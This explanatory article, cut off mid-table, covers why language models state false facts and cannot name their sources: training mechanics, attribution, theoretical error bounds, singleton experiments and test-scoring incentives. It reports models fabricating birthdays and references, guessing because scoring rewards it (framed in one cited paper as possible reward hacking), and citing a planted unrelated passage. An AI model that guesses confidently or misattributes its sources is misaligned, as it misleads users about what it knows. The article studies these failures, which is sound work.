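# Why language models make factual errors and cannot name their sources, especially on rare subjects and recent events

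## How a language model comes to state facts, and what naming a source would mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People now ask chat assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, the factual questions they used to take to a search engine or an encyclopedia. Many of the answers are right, but some are false and read just as fluently. A model working without a search engine also usually cannot identify the document a statement came from. Both problems are worse for subjects that few documents cover and for events more recent than the model's training data.

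In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three models for the title of his dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong date (2002, 2005 and 2007). He finished it in 2001. Plausible falsehoods like these are usually called hallucinations.

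### From a training document to an answer

An answer from OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, included the clause "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". The institute publishes the models' training data, so anyone can compare the clause with it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches this data for word-for-word matches with a model's output. For this clause, the tool returned ten training documents.

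Those ten documents are among 3.2 billion in OLMo's training data. Before training, a program splits all the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to Anthropic's September 2026 documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1*, a million tokens is roughly 555,000 words for the company's current models. OLMo's documents total 4.6 trillion tokens.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives the clause as far as "was built for the" and computes a probability for every token that might follow. Suppose that early on it gives "1962" (treated here as a single token) a probability of 0.02. The training procedure scores this with a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next, which here is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. The model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of connections inside the network, and a large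 model has billions of them. The procedure shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. If the clause turns up often enough, the probability of "1962" might climb to 0.9, where the loss is about 0.1.

Every document in the collection adjusts the same weights. The largest OLMo model has 32 billion weights, or about 144 training tokens for each one, so no weight can be reserved for the Space Needle. The adjustment that made "1962" more likely also slightly changed what the model does with other sentences, and billions of later documents changed the same weights again. Training keeps no record of which document caused which change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* makes the stronger claim that the models keep no copies of the text they train on. That claim is about how the text is stored. A model can still reproduce a string word for word,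 but without a label identifying its source.

Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) point out in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* that language models are normally trained on text "disjoint from its origin", so the training data includes the words of a web page but not its address. Some experimenters have since added document identifiers to the training text. Training text does contain citations, but an article gives them for statements it took from elsewhere, not for its own. A model can learn from these citations what a reference looks like. Shaier and colleagues note that Galactica, a model Meta intended for scientific writing, produced citations, but the cited documents frequently did not exist. A citation to a work that does not exist is called a fabricated reference.

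Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular habit of answering questions. In post-training, developers train it further on example replies, then reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. After this, the model answers when asked about the Space Needle. During post-training, a model can also learn abstention, the habit of replying "I don't know".

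When a user asks, the model computes probabilities for the first token of the reply, the software draws one, appends it and repeats. This is sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens win the draw. With "1962" at 0.9, nearly every draw is right. For an obscure person's birthday the probability may lie thinly across hundreds of dates, yet whichever one the software draws comes out as a well-formed date in a well-formed sentence. The wording gives no hint of how the probability was spread. (Whether a model's probabilities match how often it is right is the question of calibration.)

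So far the model has worked closed-book, using only its weights. The knowledge it can state this way is called parametric knowledge. Many products add retrieval, in which software fetches documents and places them in the model's input before or while it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT with its web access, and a test of one may not predict how the other performs. Many recent models also generate intermediate text before the final answer, called a chain of thought or thinking. Temperature, prompt, amount of thinking and access to search are generation settings, which change how a trained model runs without changing its weights.

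### Rare facts and recent facts

The Space Needle clause is easy because many pages repeat it. A long-tail fact appears in few training documents, and the extreme case is a singleton, which appears in exactly one place. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an older example. When asked for the chief executive of the Italian insurer Assicurazioni Generali, a model built for finance correctly named Philippe Donnet, while the general-purpose GPT-NeoX named three other people.

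Recent events pose a different problem, because text about them may not have existed when the developer collected the training data. The training cutoff, the date after which no text entered that data, is a poor guide to what a model can report about the months just before it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was trained on data up to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, but the company's documentation gives February 2025 as its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which its knowledge is most extensive. For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. A developer's single date is an average over subjects. The effective cutoff, the point to which a model's knowledge of one subject reaches, can differ between football and tax law.

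### Two meanings of attribution

Asking where a statement came from can mean two things, and researchers have used the word "attribution" for both. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguished the two in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution looks for a supporting source, which is any document that backs up the statement, whether or not the model trained on it. The same documents would support the same sentence from a different model. Contributive attribution looks for the training origin, which is the set of training documents that caused the model to make the statement.

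They define the second counterfactually. A training document contributed to an answer if the model, retrained without that document, gives an answer with different content. Suppose the original model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the retrained model answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the missing document contributed. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the content is unchanged and the document did not contribute. This definition is awkward for common facts. If one of the ten Space Needle pages were removed, the other nine would probably preserve the answer, so no single page would pass the test even though the ten together might. Retraining a large model for each document is also far too expensive, so researchers estimate the effect instead.

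In one such estimate, the passage ranked highest did not support the model's correct answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-weight model on 365 million passages. Given the opening "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of", the model correctly added "Addis Ababa". The researchers then ranked all the passages by how closely the weight changes from each one matched the changes that would make this answer more likely. The top passage was a biography of Alemayehu Mariam, a political science professor in California who shares Shumye's first name. It does not report Shumye's death. The researchers think the model may be guessing in such cases from the association between names and nationalities.

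The ranking is approximate and sometimes just noise. For "Cadillac was formed in the city of", the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. But the mismatch between passages that influence an answer and passages that state the fact also holds on average. One extra training step on the passages the method chose raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11%, compared with 0.83% for passages from a keyword search. Yet the keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact.

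A document can also support a model's statement without having caused it, as when a web page published this morning confirms what a model says about the Space Needle. A verbatim match doesn't establish either relation. Liu and colleagues warn that the documents their tool displays are not evidence that a document caused the model's statement or supports it.

Retrieval adds another relation, between the answer and the passages in the model's input. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement and faithful if the model relied on the passage. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a 7-billion-weight model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added four words of that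 answer to the end of a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the Ledger passage was still in the input. On one set of Wikipedia questions, this happened to 52 of 371 statements. Because the matching words were planted, the figure measures how easily such words can change a citation and is only indirect evidence of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

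### The test for support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition for supporting sources, called Attributable to Identified Sources. When a system supplies a statement *s* and a passage *P*, the statement is attributable to the passage if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*".

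Most of the work is in establishing what the statement *s* means. In the paper's example, a system replies "he was 25 years old" in a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album. Nobody can check those words alone. In context, they mean that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and a source has to support that full statement. A Wikipedia paragraph that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports it, though the reader has to subtract one date from the other.

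Rashkin and colleagues turned the definition into a two-stage rating. Five annotators first read the reply without the source and judge whether they can understand it. The source is hidden at this stage because annotators who can see it tend to use it to make sense of an unclear reply. If they understand the reply, they then see the source and judge whether it supports all of the information in the reply. The reply fails if even a small detail is altered or a piece of context is missing.

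The test deliberately does not measure whether a statement is true or whether its source is reliable. If a web page wrongly dated the Space Needle to a fair in 1972, a model that repeated the date and cited the page would pass. A reader given a supporting source knows where to check the statement but still has to check it.

### Kinds of answer and kinds of error

A reply to a factual question can be correct with a supporting source, correct without one, wrong, or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues observe that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30, while another gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Both score 50%, but 29% of the answers the first model gave were wrong, compared with 50% of the second's, so the comparison depends on which figure a study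 reports.

Whether an answer counts as wrong also depends on the answer key. The model that Chang and colleagues trained placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom and was marked wrong because the key listed Australia, although both countries have a Victoria Park.

Researchers call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt, and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. Kalai and colleagues report an intrinsic error by DeepSeek-V3, which answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The prompt contained everything needed to get the right answer, one. The invented birthdays are extrinsic errors, as are most errors about rare subjects and recent events.

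*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta, proposes dividing extrinsic errors further, according to whether the answer agrees with the training data. In its example, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after Paris has held the 2024 Games. The answer is false but agrees with everything in the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. It would count as one under the broader definition, which covers any plausible falsehood. The broader definition suits a reader who wants to know whether to believe the answer, while the narrower one suits a developer, since a model that invents things and a model that is out of date need different repairs.

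No single kind of study covers the whole path from document to answer. A mathematical proof can show that some errors must follow from stated assumptions, but not how well a commercial model fits those assumptions. Researchers who train a model on invented facts control what it sees and can show cause and effect, though usually with small models and artificial text. Counts of the training documents that mention a fact use real data, but common facts differ from rare ones in more than frequency. In a finished model, researchers can test whether a fact is encoded by checking whether the model completes it in its original context, and test recall by asking for it in other words. Questions about dated events can locate the effective cutoff if they are equally hard on both sides of it. Comparisons of generation settings keep the weights fixed, so any difference in accuracy comes from how the model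 was run. Tests with web search can check passage by passage whether sources support an answer, though they seldom show how much of the answer came from the weights. Audits of assistants in use and of printed references measure the errors that reach readers, but rarely show whether the model, the search engine or the user's question caused them.

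## What the mathematics says about errors on rare facts and about guessing

Pretraining raises the probability of text that people wrote, but in the paper with the failed birthday questions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only on true sentences can still produce false ones about facts that follow no pattern. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* with an added experiment on how tests score models. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they released the first version.

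### Judging a statement and producing one

The proof compares producing a statement with the easier task of deciding whether a finished statement is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. They divide a set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. All training text comes from V. Half the test items are texts newly drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E.

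A language model can take this test without further training, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to accept a text if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise to reject it. Write m for the share of test items this rule gets wrong, and err for the probability that the model's own output is an error. Then, for any model,

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

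The ratio |V|/|E| is small when every truth has many false alternatives. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration.

The factor of two arises because only half the test items are errors. If the rule accepts an error, the model produces that error with a probability above 1/|E|, but the error appears in the test with a probability of 1/(2|E|). Accepted errors are therefore at least twice as likely in the model's output as in the test.

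The rule can also reject valid texts. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. If δ is small, about 30% of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Valid texts can account for very little of that 30%, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and so all of them together have at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be errors.

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one. The rule is therefore wrong on all the valid items, which are half the test, so m is 0.5. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

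### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free training set. Both satisfy the inequality because their δ is large enough to cancel the other terms. To conclude that a pretrained model will err, we therefore need a reason to think that its δ is small.

Some texts get a probability above the threshold from the model, and δ is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training distribution. If these shares are 50% and 60%, δ is 0.1. Multiplying the probability of each of these texts by 1.01, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to one, would lower the average loss by about 0.001. In general, the slope of the loss under this adjustment is equal in size to δ. A model with a large δ can therefore be improved easily, and training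 on that loss would normally find the improvement.

The argument concerns the loss averaged over the whole distribution, not over the training documents alone. A model that recites its training set does extremely well on those documents and fails on every new one. A small δ does not mean that a model is good, because a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 as evidence that real base models are calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and reinforcement learning made the match worse. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the same charts but warns that calibration on a multiple-choice test is not the calibration of freely generated text that its theorem requires. The charts also suggest that post-training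 may have increased δ, so the bound cannot be applied unchanged to a chat assistant.

### Facts without a pattern

A model can learn to spell a new word from other words, but everyone else's birthdays reveal nothing about Adam Kalai's. The arbitrary-facts theorem covers questions like this. Each question has one right answer, which chance picks from a list independently of all the other answers. The training data consists of N examples, each a question with either its right answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that receive an answer exactly once in the data, divided by N. Whatever the learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

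err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

The argument uses singletons because of an estimate by Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 30 of them are the only one of their species in the notebook, Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to an unrecorded species is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. This is also the chance that an entry picked at random belongs to a species that appears nowhere else in the notebook. Statisticians call the true probability that the next bird belongs to an unrecorded species the missing mass. For birthdays, the missing mass is the probability that the next birthday someone writes about belongs to a person whose birthday is absent from the training data.

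The last step uses the randomness of the facts. The training data contain no information about an absent birthday, so the date can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. Whichever dates the Is-It-Valid rule accepts for that person, it will be wrong half the time on average. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore at least roughly the missing mass, which is roughly sr.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a training set in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, and conclude that a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The smaller terms lower that figure somewhat. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so 2/min|E| is 0.0055, and the rest depends on the number of examples:

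| Training examples, N | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on err, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | −0.71 (no constraint) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.18 |

With 10,000 examples the bound is below zero, so it rules out no error rate. It becomes positive at around 330,000 examples and reaches 0.18 − δ at 100 million. No such bound could be much higher at that size, because Kalai and colleagues construct a perfectly calibrated learner whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers. With 100 million examples, this comes to 0.201.

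That learner memorises every birthday it sees, even those it sees only once, and errs only on people whose birthdays are absent. In the theorem, the number of singletons only indicates how many facts are missing altogether, so the theorem does not claim that models get singletons wrong. Training experiments are needed to find out whether a real network retains a fact it has seen once.

The figure in "20% of birthday facts" is a share of training examples, not of people, because sr is calculated over examples. Suppose a training set covers 1,000 people, of whom 200 have their birthdays mentioned once and 800 have theirs mentioned 100 times. A fifth of the people have a birthday that appears only once, but those 200 mentions are among 80,200 examples, so sr is only 0.25%. The error rate is weighted the same way, since the theorem assumes that people ask each question as often as it occurs in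 the training data. Users who ask about obscure people more often than that should expect more errors. The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement of a real training set.

The analysis also makes the idealised assumptions that the training data contains no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect relaxing either assumption to produce more errors, because a model could then copy false statements or go wrong in more ways. Relaxing the assumption that facts have no pattern would reduce errors. A surname may hint at a nationality, for example, and an informed guess is right more often than a random one. The bound is also weak for questions with few possible answers. A month of birth has 11 wrong answers, so 2/min|E| is 0.18, and subtracting this from a 20% singleton rate leaves only about 2%. For a yes-or-no question, 2/min|E| is 2, so the bound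 is always negative and gives no information.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of the result for models that generate text without a prompt and never abstain. Their example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because many people write sentences like this. But a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole posts will mostly report lunches that never happened. If half of all such posts in the training data report something that appears there only once, the bound implies that about half of the posts a calibrated model writes are invented.

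### Fabricated references and other errors of poor models

Fabricated references do not fit this explanation well. Kalai and Vempala note that a publication usually appears in many places, such as its author's web page, a CV and several indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and pretraining creates no statistical need to invent them. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. A lower bound near zero is consistent with any error rate, so these errors do not contradict the theorem, but they must have another cause.

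Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor model, one that represents some kind of knowledge badly however much data it sees. A neural network, for example, stores publication titles less reliably than a database would. Their clearest example is the much older trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two and so can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only possible endings and both openings are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. The earlier bound gives no useful minimum here, because each opening has one right and one wrong ending, so |V|/|E| is 1. Kalai and colleagues prove separately that, for questions with exactly one right answer among C choices and no option to abstain, err is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification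 rate that any model of the same type can reach, whatever threshold it uses. No trigram model can separate the right endings from the wrong ones, so that rate is 0.5, and with two choices err is at least 0.5.

A modern example is counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 got this wrong. It reads the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that generates thinking, spelled the word out and found one D. The two models probably had similar training data, so Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error to the model and not to missing facts. Their diagnosis is more tentative for references, where they offer no similar comparison.

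These proofs also do not explain why a model cannot name its sources. They classify texts only as valid or erroneous and include nothing about source documents. The ideal learner that memorises every birthday keeps no record of which example supplied which date, so a model could make no errors and still be unable to say where its statements came from.

### Experiments on the singleton bound

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether error rates rise with the singleton rate. They took film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and repeated some more than others to control the share that appeared only once. They trained simple models on 10,000 records at a time. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose roughly in a straight line from about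 0% to about 50%.

A rise to only 50% is compatible with the theorem, because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, rose too. But Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not check it number by number. They also used bigram models, which choose each field based only on the one before it. After "Drama", such a model may pick the year of any drama in the data. Some of the false records therefore come from this limitation and would occur even if no facts were missing.

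The researchers also fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer false statements. They then tried making the models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating some training examples. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times towards the end of training the smallest T5 model, false statements in its freely generated biographies fell by about 40%, as the theorem gave reason to hope. The same late repetition made both GPT-2 models worse. These two improved, by 8–10%, only when the repetition came at the start of training. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models.

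The 40% reduction in errors may not carry over to questions about a particular person. When Miao and Kearns prompted the model for a named person's details, its accuracy stayed about the same as before. They think repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well, so it produces uncertain ones less often, and they warn that it may become prone to producing the repeated facts. The drop in errors would then come largely from a change in which facts the model produces.

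Kalai and colleagues cite this study as largely confirming their account, but the study isn't fully independent of them. The published version lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and institutions of Adam Kalai and Santosh S. Vempala.

More recent work tests the effect of spreading probability out. Differential privacy does this by adding noise during training so that no single example has much influence on the model. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles about AI that were newer than its original training data, then had it write articles on the same topics. An automatic checker found support for 37.7% of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with moderate privacy and 31.6% with strict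 privacy, compared with 32.9% before any fine-tuning. The difference between ordinary fine-tuning and moderate privacy was not statistically significant on these articles.

The noise flattened the model's probabilities, which may have made false alternatives more likely to be sampled. It also made facts harder to learn, and a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. The experiment can't separate these effects, but it does show that a model prevented from learning rare facts produces false ones instead of simply leaving them out.

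### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages this. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. On 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses gains about three points and states about 997 false birthdays. Abstaining is never the best reply under this scoring, because at least one answer always has some chance of being right.

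"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten tests used in influential leaderboards. Nine give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so a made-up answer may still score higher than "I don't know."

The remedy they propose is a penalty for wrong answers, of the kind some school examinations have used. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has probability q of being right can expect q − (1 − q)L points from giving it. This is positive exactly when q is greater than L/(1 + L). For answering to pay only above a confidence target t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

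L = t/(1 − t)

A target of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 a penalty of 3 (0.75/0.25), and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. The 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which the 2026 version corrects. With a penalty of 2, a model that is 70% likely to be right gains 0.1 points on average by answering, even though the instructions call for 75% confidence. With the correct penalty of 3, it loses 0.2 points on average.

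Penalizing errors is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that established tests should adopt this practice because developers give less attention to special tests for hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, no single level of caution is best, because heavier penalties favor more cautious models. Stating the penalty lets one model adjust its caution to match.

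Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each of four models answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised all four average scores, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

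Most of that reversal comes from the penalty, not from announcing it. The safeguard also raised all four scores when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models. Announcing the rule did help when there was no penalty. The researchers told the models to make their best guess and changed the safeguard to pick the better of two answers, and accuracy rose slightly. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without stated penalties are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell an assistant how serious a mistake would be.

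None of this measures how much of today's guessing results from the way tests are scored. The proof identifies the best strategy on a test, but the claim that developers have trained models towards that strategy is based on how prominently their reports feature these tests. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, without separating them by experiment. The paper proposes comparing questions that have obscure but real answers with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either kind, but the honest reply differs.

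Web search doesn't remove the incentive. When a search finds nothing conclusive, a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess over "I don't know".

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues summarise two studies, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025), that reach broader conclusions from weaker assumptions. Both find a trade-off between validity and breadth. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. For example, a learner that has seen 4, 8, 16 and 32 can't tell whether the rule is "powers of two" or "even numbers". Producing only powers of two is safe under both rules, but it leaves out 6, which is valid if the rule is "even numbers" and an error if it is "powers of two". Both rules are simple patterns,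 so this problem is separate from the difficulty with birthdays.

The most quoted result comes from *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) sets out this line of argument, which starts with a list of all possible models and a list of all possible questions. The "true" answer to the first question is defined as something other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once.

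Mohsin and colleagues extend this to infinitely many errors per model, but their printed proof has a flaw. It picks the model to contradict at step k by the formula k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so each model comes up only once. An order that keeps returning to every model, such as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, fixes the proof.

A second argument uses the question of whether a given program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. Suppose a model were wrong about only finitely many programs. Someone could list those programs with their correct answers, check the list first, and ask the model about every other program. Together, the list and the model would answer correctly for every program, which Turing showed to be impossible. So the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

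Both arguments are sound once repaired, but we can learn little from them about errors on facts such as birthdays. The first defines the true answers so that they contradict the models' answers, and neither gives a rate of error on questions people actually ask. The dispute with Kalai and colleagues is over abstention. They describe a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. The argument about whether programs stop rules out this option by definition, because the model may answer only yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues themselves write that refusing such a question "reveals incompleteness", which is a different fault from stating something false.

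Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and strictly speaking only for calibrated ones. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* includes the same condition, and Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. A program can avoid hallucinating by abstaining on everything outside a fixed list, but it is then of little use to someone with a new question. The results on breadth suggest that it is hard to avoid hallucination without some such loss of usefulness.

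### Errors about facts the model can state

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account, which starts with models that have the relevant fact and still answer wrongly. In one example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car needs to be at the car wash. Hu and colleagues think the frequent association between short distances and walking overrides the rarer but decisive cue, the car wash. Similarly, a model given a description of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" may still answer "Einstein".

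Their theorem compares the probability of the tempting answer with that of the right one. Under their assumptions, this ratio is at least about as large as the ratio of how often the two associations occurred in training, so the model favors the more common association. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. One is that, once the prompt has introduced both cues, the rest of its wording does not shift the balance between them, which leaves frequency to decide. Hu and colleagues expect this to hold for cues that seldom occurred together in training, and accept that a model trained on many examples of them together may answer correctly.

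The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. In 2,925 questions, a short biography fitted two similar scientists until a final fact ruled one out. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, all without web access, chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. Many of these errors occurred even where the model had answered separate questions about the facts correctly. In 500 everyday problems like the car wash, Gemini made 18 mistakes and DeepSeek 182. The questions were designed to elicit such errors, so these rates do not estimate how often they occur in ordinary use.

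Hu and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it violates a condition in the prompt, whereas the arbitrary-facts theorem is about answers that the training data never supplied. The same model can make both kinds of error, and they need different fixes. Adding a document that gives Adam Kalai's birthday might fix an error caused by missing data, but it would not help a model that already answers the separate questions about two scientists correctly and then picks the wrong scientist.

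## Training experiments with invented facts

The arbitrary-facts theorem does not settle whether a real network retains a fact that appears only once in its training data. This is hard to test with web text, because researchers cannot easily establish how often, or in what words, a given birthday appeared. They therefore invent people, whom the model can learn about only from the sentences they write, and control the number, wording and order of those sentences.

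In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, and many later experiments use the same design. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, all drawn independently at random, plus a work city determined by the employer. Each biography has six template sentences and might begin "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." Allen-Zhu and Li trained a network with the GPT-2 design and 124 million weights on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

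### Memorised facts that a model cannot use

A network trained on one fixed biography per person, repeated hundreds of times, could complete the biographies almost perfectly but correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the people in the test half. It had encoded the facts but could not retrieve them to answer questions. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. It was 41% with rewording alone and 70% when the same six sentences were shuffled five times. A network more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes on the fixed biographies, still failed on the questions.

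To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the network's internal state at different points in a biography. With fixed biographies, the employer classifier was correct about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The network had apparently tied the employer to the preceding facts (birth date, birth city and university) and not to the person, but a question supplies only the person's name. With varied biographies, the classifiers could read nearly every attribute as soon as the person's name had appeared.

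A singleton, a fact that appears only once in the training data, is hard to recall both because it isn't repeated and because it has only one wording. Training on varied biographies of other people can help. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, then fine-tuned on questions about only the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though each still had the same single biography. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't help in this way. Mixing questions about half of the people into the training data from the start also worked, giving 86.6% accuracy on the other half.

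Allen-Zhu and Li recommended rewriting important but rare documents before pretraining, and developers have since tried this with real text. *AFCS* (2026) describes a method that rewrites Wikipedia text around its individual facts. Using this text for 5 billion of the 100 billion tokens in a late stage of training raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3 on PopQA from 23.2% to 26.1%. PopQA is a set of questions about subjects that vary widely in popularity. In separate runs, the method beat an earlier way of rephrasing text on the least-viewed subjects, by 5.7 points in a model with 7 billion weights and by 7.7 points in one with 32 billion. The two methods performed similarly on the most-viewed subjects. Rewriting therefore helps beyond templates and tiny networks, although the improved OLMo still missed almost three-quarters of the PopQA questions.

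Rewriting can't supply a fact that the source lacks. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that models trained entirely on synthetic text were more factually precise than models trained on 10 to 140 times as many tokens. The test covered 500 subjects from the 52,183 Wikipedia articles used to seed the synthetic text, so it provides little evidence about other subjects.

### How many facts fit in the weights

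Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and choosing among n options takes log₂ n bits. For the invented people this gives:

| Attribute | Equally likely options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun group | 2 | 1.00 |
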